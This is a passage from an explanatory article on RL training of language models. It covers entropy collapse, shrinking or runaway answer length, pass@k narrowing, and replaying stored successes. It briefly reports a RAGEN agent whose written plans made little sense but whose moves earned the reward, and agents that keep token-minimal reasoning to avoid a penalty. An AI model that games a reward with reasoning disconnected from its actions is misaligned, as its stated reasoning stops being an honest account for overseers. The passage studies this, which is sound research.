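|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8 | 84.2 | 45.8 |
| With clip-higher | 35.6 | 77.2 | 47.2 |
| With Clip-Cov | 32.3 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
| With KL-Cov | 36.8 | 84.6 | 52.2 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published averages were much closer, at 38.6 for GRPO and 40.6 for KL-Cov. KL-Cov's published average was also slightly higher than Clip-Cov's, but Clip-Cov has the higher plain average of the seven scores, so the order of these two methods is uncertain.

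More entropy doesn't always lead to better answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods at two model sizes and found no stable ranking. One method, GTPO, drove entropy nearly to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it answered 71% of MATH-500 questions correctly. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the opposite danger, *entropy explosion*, in which a model's choices become so random that learning slows. It reports that clip-higher prevented collapse but not a later stall in performance.

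Simply rewarding uncertainty often fails too. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) tested methods that give a larger advantage to tokens the model is uncertain about. The model then learns more strongly from those tokens, so their entropy changes faster, which can hasten the collapse the methods are meant to prevent.

### Answers that shrink and answers that never end

The closest measured counterpart to dying at once is agents writing less before they act. Wang and colleagues measured the average number of reasoning tokens in *RAGEN*. In the reversed Bandit task, the arms' names suggest the wrong payoffs.

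| Training step | Bandit | Reversed Bandit | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | 69 | 307 |
| 100 | 26 | 34 | 105 |
| 200 | 18 | 31 | 90 |

A length penalty can't explain this, because the Sokoban task penalized moves but not words. The researchers also subtracted 0.1 if an answer lacked the required reasoning section, which encouraged the agent to include some reasoning, however brief or wrong. In one successful Sokoban episode, the agent's stated plans made little sense, but its moves happened to put the box on the target, so it received the reward.

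In Sokoban, it may have made sense for agents to shorten their reasoning. Agents trained without written reasoning solved 20.7% of puzzles, against 21.5% for those trained with it, and they did better than the reasoning agents when the puzzles used unfamiliar symbols. In Bandit, however, agents with reasoning succeeded 100% of the time and those without it 81%. Agents also kept more of their reasoning in the reversed Bandit task, where the obvious guess is wrong. They therefore seem to shorten their reasoning most on tasks where it adds least to the reward.

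Wang and colleagues later found that reasoning got shorter in all eight sets of runs, which they interpret as a sign of template collapse. Two of the sets were from Sokoban, one with their filter and one without. The filter improved success, but reasoning got shorter in both sets, so length alone is a poor measure of whether an agent has collapsed.

Neither *RAGEN* paper reports agents that gave up immediately to reduce their penalties. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes one run with Clip-Cov in which the model did well early on but its response length later collapsed. It presents this as evidence that Clip-Cov slows some collapses but does not prevent them.

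The best-measured recent failure went in the other direction. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a model with 7 billion parameters trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH-500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the token limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly all attempts now failed, so most groups had equal scores and zero advantages, and the new data contained almost no successes from which the model could relearn how to earn the reward. The score stayed near zero for the rest of training.

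Training programs often discourage overlong answers. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes how DAPO does this by adding a length term to the correctness score. As the earlier example showed, even a small penalty can strongly favour short wrong answers when a whole group fails. DAPO's sampling rule reduces this risk because it counts correct answers rather than comparing total scores, so a group of eight wrong answers doesn't enter the update even if their length penalties differ.

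### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

A model can become more accurate while solving fewer kinds of problem. Researchers test for this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a question on each try,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an untrained model solves an easy question half the time and a hard one 2% of the time. Training raises accuracy on the easy question to 95% but lowers it on the hard one to zero. Average accuracy on a single try rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 64 tries, the untrained model almost certainly solves the easy question at least once and has a 73% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 86%. The trained model averages 50% because it never solves the hard question.

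Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning narrows models in this way. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* summarises their finding as a smaller *reasoning boundary*, meaning that the trained model performs better but explores a narrower range of reasoning. The paper accepts that this happens but suggests that the clipping limits may be a central cause. If so, researchers could avoid some of the narrowing by setting those limits better, without giving up reinforcement learning.

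*Scaling Up RL* argues more optimistically that prolonged training can bring out diverse reasoning. It uses DAPO's separate clipping limits and sampling rule, and reports that the higher upper limit helped retain entropy and reduced premature collapse. Retaining entropy lets a model keep producing varied responses, but *RAGEN-2* shows that varied text can still be useless. Evidence that training has widened a model's abilities would have to include the trained model solving questions that the original model fails even after many tries.

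*Not All Entropy Is Equal* shows that which training method scores best can depend on the number of tries. When its larger models always chose the most likely token, the one trained with DAPO had the highest accuracy on MATH-500, at 77.2%. With 64 tries, it solved 92.6%, while KL-Cov reached 94.0% and another method 94.8%. These figures compare the training methods only with one another, not with the original model, so they don't settle the dispute.

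The group method makes very hard questions difficult to learn from. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight tries contains a success only 0.8% of the time. DAPO's rule discards the other groups, which saves computation but doesn't make successes more common. The model may still improve on such a question by learning a useful skill from easier ones.

### Replaying old answers

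A replay memory could in principle supply the missing successes. If a program added one stored correct answer to seven new failures, the group's scores would no longer be equal. The stored answer would receive an advantage of 2.65, which would give the model that stopped finishing its answers something to learn from.

The usual PPO and GRPO formulas would weaken this lesson, most of all for good answers the model has almost stopped giving. They multiply the advantage by a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the stored answer. If a crucial token's probability has fallen from 20% to 0.2%, the ratio is 0.01, and the update encourages that token only a hundredth as strongly as it would a newly generated token with the same advantage.

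Wang and colleagues left replay memories out of *RAGEN* and list this as a limitation. They did test a simpler form of reuse, training the agent on the same episodes for five or ten updates before collecting new ones. Agents with fresh episodes for every update learned faster and generalised better. But that experiment reused whole batches of recent episodes, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of keeping a few rare successes for a long time.

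Self-ReSET, which trains a language model to recover from stored unsafe beginnings, suggests a way around the ratio problem. If the current model writes the continuation, the new tokens start with a ratio of 1, no matter how old the stored beginning is. Starting Atari games from saved positions works the same way, because the agent still learns from its own actions.
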